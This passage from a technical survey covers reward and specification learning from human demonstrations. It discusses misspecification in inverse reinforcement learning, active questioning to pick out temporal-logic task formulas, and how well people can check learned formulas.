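To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how people turn rewards into actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways this inference can fail. Either people don't choose as the model assumes, or the learner's functions are too simple to represent how they choose. In the first case, the learner can still find a reward that fits the behaviour, but it may not be the demonstrator's, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

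*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies which errors of the first kind are harmless. It assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy and finds a reward that would produce this policy under the learner's own model. An error is harmless if the inferred reward meets a chosen standard whatever the true reward is. The paper uses two standards. One requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the other requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

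| Model of the demonstrator | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann: chooses actions in proportion to $e^{\beta Q}$ | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Includes a wrong degree of randomness; the full set has no simple description | Only a wrong degree of randomness |

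Here $Q$ is the best expected return after taking the action. Misjudging the degree of randomness does no harm. If the learner thinks a person is twice as random as they really are, all the inferred rewards double, and the best policy stays the same.

The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models look similar, but confusing them can make the learned reward wrong. Suppose a left-hand route gives a reward of 1, while a right-hand route gives 0.9 and then a choice of two equally good doors. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting values that extra choice at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so it goes right 64% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model wrongly concludes that the right-hand route gives more reward.

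The learner can also make the reverse mistake. If the right-hand route has a reward of 1.1, a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ goes right 52% of the time, and a learner that uses the maximum-entropy model infers that the left-hand route has the higher reward. Topper and colleagues use the Boltzmann model and Shehab and colleagues use maximum entropy, so their methods could infer different rewards from the same recordings.

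#### Wrong discounting

None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor, because potential-based shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for the discount factor used to calculate it.

In the corridor, shaping with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 12 at $u_1$ gives a reward of 10.8 for reaching A, −1.2 for each further move before B and −11 for completing the task. This reward fits the demonstrations exactly as well as a reward of 1 at the end. A robot that has been to A and is back at M loses 11 by finishing and 12 by never finishing, so it finishes. If $\gamma$ is lowered to 0.89 and the rewards stay the same, never finishing loses 10.9, so the robot walks back and forth forever.

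Skalse and Abate measure how bad such errors can get using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. A reward at a small distance from the true one can never lead to much worse behaviour. They proved that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the learned reward and the true one. If the learner has everything right but the robot later plans with a different discount factor, the distance can reach 1.

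People may not have a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, for instance by dividing a reward by one plus the delay. Suppose someone can reach a charger worth 1 in six steps or a better one worth 1.5 in eight. The better charger has the higher discounted value, 0.167 compared with 0.143. Five steps later, the delays are one and three steps, and the nearer charger has the higher value, 0.5 compared with 0.375, so the person changes course. With a fixed $\gamma$, the comparison is always between 1 and $1.5\gamma^2$, so the preference never reverses. A learner that assumes a fixed $\gamma$ has to treat one of the choices as a mistake or infer a nonexistent reward along the way.

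#### Wrong dynamics

A mistaken belief about how the environment responds to actions has the same effect. Suppose an action works 80% of the time and otherwise the robot slips into water. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.8. An absurd reward of −24 for success and 100 for slipping also averages 0.8, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two. If the chance of slipping is really 19%, the averages become 0.81 and −0.44. Given a safe alternative worth 0.5, the first reward still favours the risky action, but the second now favours the alternative.

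The correct interpretation of a demonstration depends on what the demonstrator believes. Suppose someone rejects a shortcut beside the water that would save them 1 unit of effort, because they think the chance of slipping is 20%. Their choice implies that avoiding getting wet is worth more than 5 units of effort to them. A learner that assumes they believe the true chance, 5%, would infer that it is worth more than 20. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) includes such beliefs among the things that behaviour does not determine, and examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation given that uncertainty.

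In this last example, the inferred cost is wrong by the same factor as the belief, which is much less extreme than −24 and 100. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards and don't show that typical errors are large. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them.

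They also proved that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. This result needs a similar caution, because the proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the demonstrator hardly cares what happens. For example, if two actions have rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, a demonstrator with $\lambda = 1$ chooses the better one 50.5% of the time, and a tiny error in that figure can reverse the inferred preference. Such errors matter less when the demonstrator cares about the task.

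#### From Markov rewards to the product process

These results apply to Markov rewards over states that the learner can see. They also apply to the product process, whose states are pairs of an original state and an automaton node, if someone supplies the correct automaton and the demonstrator keeps track of the current node.

A reward machine can't represent every reward over those pairs, because its output depends only on the node and the label. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2023), shows that limiting the possible rewards hardly affects which errors a model is robust to, but may rule out the examples used to prove the negative results. The corridor example still holds under this limit, because shaping a reward machine with a potential that depends only on the node produces another reward machine.

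A single reward for completing the task does rule out that example. Skalse and Abate say that if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Their claim holds in the corridor, where every move works, but it can fail when actions are unreliable, as in the earlier choice between a three-move route that works 80% of the time and a ten-move route that always works. Both routes could end with the same rewarded transition, but the best choice still depends on the discount factor.

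If the learner must also infer the automaton, the theorems no longer apply, because they assume that the learner and the demonstrator share a set of states. A missing node can make a careful demonstrator look random. Suppose a cell lies between a charger and a drying tile. Demonstrators go to the charger if they arrive dry, as 70% do, and to the drying tile if they arrive wet. For a learner whose automaton has no "wet" node, these are all choices from the same state, and 70% of them are for the charger. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\lambda = 1$, it infers that the charger is better by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The best policy under this reward is always to go to the charger, wet or dry. Adjusting the assumed degree of randomness changes the 0.85 but not the policy.

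Finding the nodes can depend less on the model of the demonstrator than fitting the rewards does. Shehab and colleagues find them by comparing histories, which works under any model where the demonstrator's choice depends only on the state and the node, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether that model is Boltzmann or maximum-entropy. Topper and colleagues score the nodes and rewards together, so a wrong model can affect both.

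#### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, not a model of how people make mistakes. The method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators' shortfalls are at most $\epsilon$. These conditions are linear, so standard solvers can handle them, and adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards.

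Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the limits are large enough to keep the true reward. The first gives a small error if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small. The second requires the demonstrators together to provide evidence against every seriously wrong reward, but none of them has to be close to optimal.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. In the other, the first demonstrator knew one, the second knew two, and so on. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect:

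| What each demonstrator knew | Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| One more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| One more portal than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

The maximum-entropy method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often, which included walking past portals they didn't know about. The new method could combine the knowledge of 20 people who each knew about a different part of the task.

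Even so, many rewards usually remain, including a constant reward. Kim and colleagues look for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. They learn only Markov rewards, so a task with ordered sub-goals would need the product process.

The limits are the weak point, because people rarely know how far a demonstrator is from optimal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. Applying the same idea to three candidate tasks in the corridor, each with a reward of 1 on completion and $\gamma = 0.9$, shows what happens when a limit is too tight. One demonstrator goes from M to B, then to A and back to B. Another goes from M to A and then to B.

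| Task | Shortfall of the first demonstrator | Shortfall of the second demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.15 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.81 |
| A and B in either order | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.2 for both demonstrators, "A, then B" and "either order" remain possible. With a limit of 0.1, the first demonstrator's detour rules out "A, then B", so the learner concludes that the order doesn't matter.

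## Checking a learned reward before it is used

A learner that wrongly concludes that A and B can come in either order needs only one answer to correct it. Someone shows the person an execution that visits B, then A, and stops, and asks whether it completes the task. If it doesn't, "either order" is wrong. A full check has four steps:

1. List the formulas that still fit the demonstrations.
2. Find an execution on which two of them disagree.
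3. Ask the person whether that execution is acceptable, drop every formula that disagrees with the answer, and repeat until no execution separates the formulas that remain.
4. Train a policy and run it in layouts that differ from the demonstrated one.

Suppose the only demonstration in the corridor is M, A, M, B. All six of these tasks fit it:

| Task | M, B, M, A | M, B, M, A, M, B |
|---|---|---|
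| Anything at all | accepts | accepts |
| Visit A | accepts | accepts |
| Visit A and B in either order | accepts | accepts |
| Visit A, then B | rejects | accepts |
| Visit A, then B, without visiting B before A | rejects | rejects |
| Be at A after one move, and at B later | rejects | rejects |

If the person rejects M, B, M, A but accepts the longer execution, only "A, then B" remains. If the person rejects both, the last two tasks remain, and no execution that starts at M can distinguish them. The robot has to start at A instead. The execution A, M, B distinguishes them because it satisfies the rule against visiting B early but breaks the rule about the first move.

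### Finding the execution to ask about

Roy and Huang search from the shortest executions upwards and track what the robot still has to do under each formula. If the robot reaches A first, only B remains under both "A, then B" and "either order". No later move can distinguish the two formulas, so the search abandons that branch. If the robot reaches B first, it still has to visit A and then B under "A, then B", but only A under "either order". When it then reaches A, it has satisfied "either order" but not "A, then B", so this is the execution to ask about.

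Stopping the comparison early is risky. In simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service, one version of the method stopped when it couldn't distinguish the current formula from any of the three smallest rivals. It found the task in only 40 of 80 runs, because those rivals were often other ways of writing the same formula. Comparing all the rivals avoids this but takes about four more questions per run.

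Human teachers, unlike the program in these tests, will also make mistakes, and a single mistake can permanently eliminate the correct formula. A person who misjudges 5% of executions has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 answers, roughly the number the method needed when it could ask about any sequence of events.

### Letting the robot act out the question

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives each formula a probability instead of keeping or dropping it. The probability that an execution is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. The robot performs the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, and the person accepts or rejects it.

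Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives "A, then B" a probability of 50%, "either order" 30% and "visit A" 20%. Going to A and stopping has a 20% probability of being acceptable, while going to B, then A, and stopping has a 50% probability, so the robot does the second. It first trains a temporary policy that earns a reward only for ending the task that way.

The update uses the same clause-counting rule that produced the unwanted fork-before-spoon rule. If the person accepts the execution, the probability of "A, then B" drops to almost zero. The weight of each of the other two formulas doubles for every clause it contains. "Either order" has one more clause than "visit A", so it ends up with a probability of 75% and "visit A" with 25%. If the person rejects the execution, "A, then B" gets nearly all the probability. A rejection barely distinguishes between long formulas that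 are consistent with it, because it multiplies the weight of a formula with $k$ clauses by $2^k/(2^k-1)$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

#### Questions compared with more demonstrations

In simulations, an agent had to visit up to five places and avoid up to five threats. Shah and colleagues gave the learner two demonstrations and then let it ask one to six questions, with 200 runs for each number of questions. For comparison, a second learner received the same total number of executions, all demonstrations, and a third asked about random executions.

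The learner that chose its questions ended up closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The learner with only demonstrations became about as confident, but more often in the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations kept increasing the probability of overly strict formulas. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the simulated teacher was always right and the true formulas came from the learner's own prior.

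Twenty-seven people then taught a robot arm to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by video link. After each person gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, the robot set the table three times. It made no mistakes in the 81 tests. But the most probable formula matched the true one exactly for only 16 of the 27 people, and differed from it by a single clause for another six.

This is good evidence that a few yes-or-no answers from ordinary people can be enough for a short task. It doesn't show that questions work better with people than extra demonstrations do, because nobody in the study taught the robot with five demonstrations. The results also show that correct behaviour in a familiar setting doesn't prove the formula is right.

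### Adding the person's own explanation

People can often explain part of a task that their demonstrations leave unclear. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, combined an example with a description and asked users about behaviours that satisfied some candidate specifications but not others. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) combines a description, a few demonstrations and questions to the user.

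In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), Gupta, Komp and colleagues gave written explanations and demonstrations to ChatGPT 4.0, which proposed five formulas. If none fitted the demonstrations well enough, their tool, Janaka, replaced parts of the best ones and used a constraint solver to find a better fit.

The final formula was judged good enough to express the intended task in 16 of 17 cases. The solver improved the language model's formula in 12 cases. Giving the model the demonstrations as well as the explanation improved its formula in 10 cases and made no difference in three. The language model produced nothing useful from demonstrations alone, and neither did the solver when it started from scratch.

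"Good enough" was a generous standard, however. In one case, a user who logs in has to stay logged in until they log out or the session expires:

$$G\big(\text{login} \Rightarrow X(\text{active}\; U\; (\text{expiry} \vee \text{logout}))\big).$$

ChatGPT wrote $F$ instead of the initial $G$, so any execution with at least one step without a login satisfies its formula. Janaka restored the $G$ but also replaced $X$ with another $G$. Under its formula, someone who has logged in once must be active, logging out or timing out at every later step, so they can never log out and stay away. This formula scored 4.25 out of 5. A question about a user who logs out and stays away would have exposed the error.

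The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves and generated the demonstrations from the true formulas. Real explanations are more likely to leave something out.

In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) deal with such an omission on the coloured grid. Their written description covers the lava and the charger but leaves out the drying rule. A language model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as whether it is acceptable to visit a red tile and then a blue one. DISS, which searches demonstrations for surprising choices, supplies other labels, and the detour to the drying tile reveals the missing rule.

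Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to find the right automaton consistently. Letting the language model answer "unsure" helped a lot, because it otherwise tended to invent an answer where the description gave none. When the researchers instead asked it for a whole automaton, the one it produced had little to do with the task, though language models have improved greatly since then.

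An explanation can also mislead the learner. In 2026, Roy and Huang tested hints about the kind of rule involved, such as an ordering rule. When the learner used correct hints to rule out formulas, it needed 10% fewer questions with arbitrary sequences and 16% fewer in the simulated environments. Wrong hints used this way made it miss the task in 26 of 100 runs with arbitrary sequences and 37 of 80 in the simulated environments. When it used wrong hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still found the task every time. Using explanations to choose questions is therefore safer than using them to rule out formulas. The hints came from a program, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work.

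### Whether people can check a formula by reading it

Reading the formula seems quicker than answering questions about executions. In their 2023 study, *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can check a formula this way. They showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag and a set of STL constraints on the robots' movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the constraints.

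Each person judged 30 cases, presented as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. People preferred the English text but were no more accurate with it. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

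Participants were usually right about valid constraints but usually wrong about constraints that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. This is a serious weakness when checking a formula learned from demonstrations, because such a formula always allows at least one good execution, and the reader has to think of a bad one that it also allows.

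In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people check constraints more carefully. They divided 55 participants into three groups and required those in two of the groups to draw routes that supported their answers. These participants had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a set of constraints to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid.

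| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a program checking the routes | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers this time, so the higher scores don't mean people had become better at the task. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke their constraints.

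Participants in both studies had a hard task because they had to consider every execution that the constraints allowed. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people judged whether single executions satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, but they had studied LTL and chose between only two answers. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find edge cases, such as executions that only just satisfy the formula, and show them to people. A separating execution serves the same purpose when there is a rival formula to compare.

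#### Reading the formula in plain language

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) had more success with plain language. A language model translates a written requirement into STL, and the system then translates the formula back into English. The user accepts this version or corrects it. In one example, the user wants a projector blind to stay closed for five minutes, but the system's English version has it "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the next formula has "always" instead of "eventually".

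In tests on 500 requirements, with an automated judge standing in for the user, this raised the accuracy of the best two models from about 89% to 99.2%. Experts checked 634 formulas that the system had accepted and found five wrong. In a separate study, real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, and in at least 92.5% of sessions with each of the four strongest models.

This doesn't contradict Siu and colleagues, because comparing a sentence with what you meant is easier than working out whether a set of constraints guarantees a win. But a reader can still fail to notice that the sentence omits a rule, and the sentence can be ambiguous. For example, "The robot visits A and then B" has the same two readings as the original instruction. A better translation would add that the robot may also visit B first. Ye and Yin didn't use demonstrations, so we don't yet know how well their method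 works for learned formulas.

### Running the policy in changed layouts

Changing the layout can expose a difference that doesn't show up in the original. If the robot in the corridor starts at B instead of M, a policy trained on "either order" goes to A and stops after two moves, while a policy trained on "A, then B" goes to A and then returns to B. On the coloured grid, removing one charger was enough to show that the learned Markov reward led the robot through lava.

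Random tests are a poor substitute for choosing the layout. Roy and Huang compared the wrong formulas from the early-stopping version of their method with the true formulas on random executions. When the executions were arbitrary sequences of events, 60 tests caught all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, 60 tests caught only 3 of 135, and 300 caught 21. The wrong formulas that the tests missed differed from the true ones on at most 0.2% of random executions.

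If an error shows up in 0.2% of executions, 60 random tests have an 11% chance of catching it, 300 have a 45% chance, and about 1,500 have a 95% chance. A single well-chosen layout can do better. A good test of the drying rule starts the robot in water with a charger nearby and the drying tile further away, because breaking the rule saves the most effort in that layout.

Running the policy can also reveal errors that no formula shows. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, a planner's guarantee of correctness is relative to the translated specification, the way its terms map onto the world, and the modelled actions. If the colour sensor mistakes a painted floor for a drying tile, the formula still looks right. The table shows how the checks apply to the errors described earlier:

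| Error | Asking about an execution | Reading the formula | Running the policy in a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Finds it if a remaining candidate includes it | Easy to overlook | Finds it if breaking the rule pays there |
| Invented requirement | Finds it if a remaining candidate leaves it out | Visible, if the reader questions it | Finds it if obeying the rule is costly or impossible there |
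| Predicate that doesn't match its meaning | Only if the person watches the real execution | No | Finds it if the layout triggers the mistake |
| Safety traded for speed | Not if the candidates are pass-or-fail formulas | Not if the weights are outside the formula | Finds it if the trade pays there |
| Wrong model of the demonstrator | Finds a wrong formula, but not wrong reward values | Same | Finds it if it changes the policy there |

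If none of the remaining formulas includes the drying rule, they all accept an execution in which the robot charges while wet. A learner that asks only about disagreements will never show that execution to the person. A few executions that all the formulas accept are therefore also worth asking about, especially ones unlike any demonstration. If the person rejects even one, either the right formula isn't among those remaining or one of the predicates is wrong.
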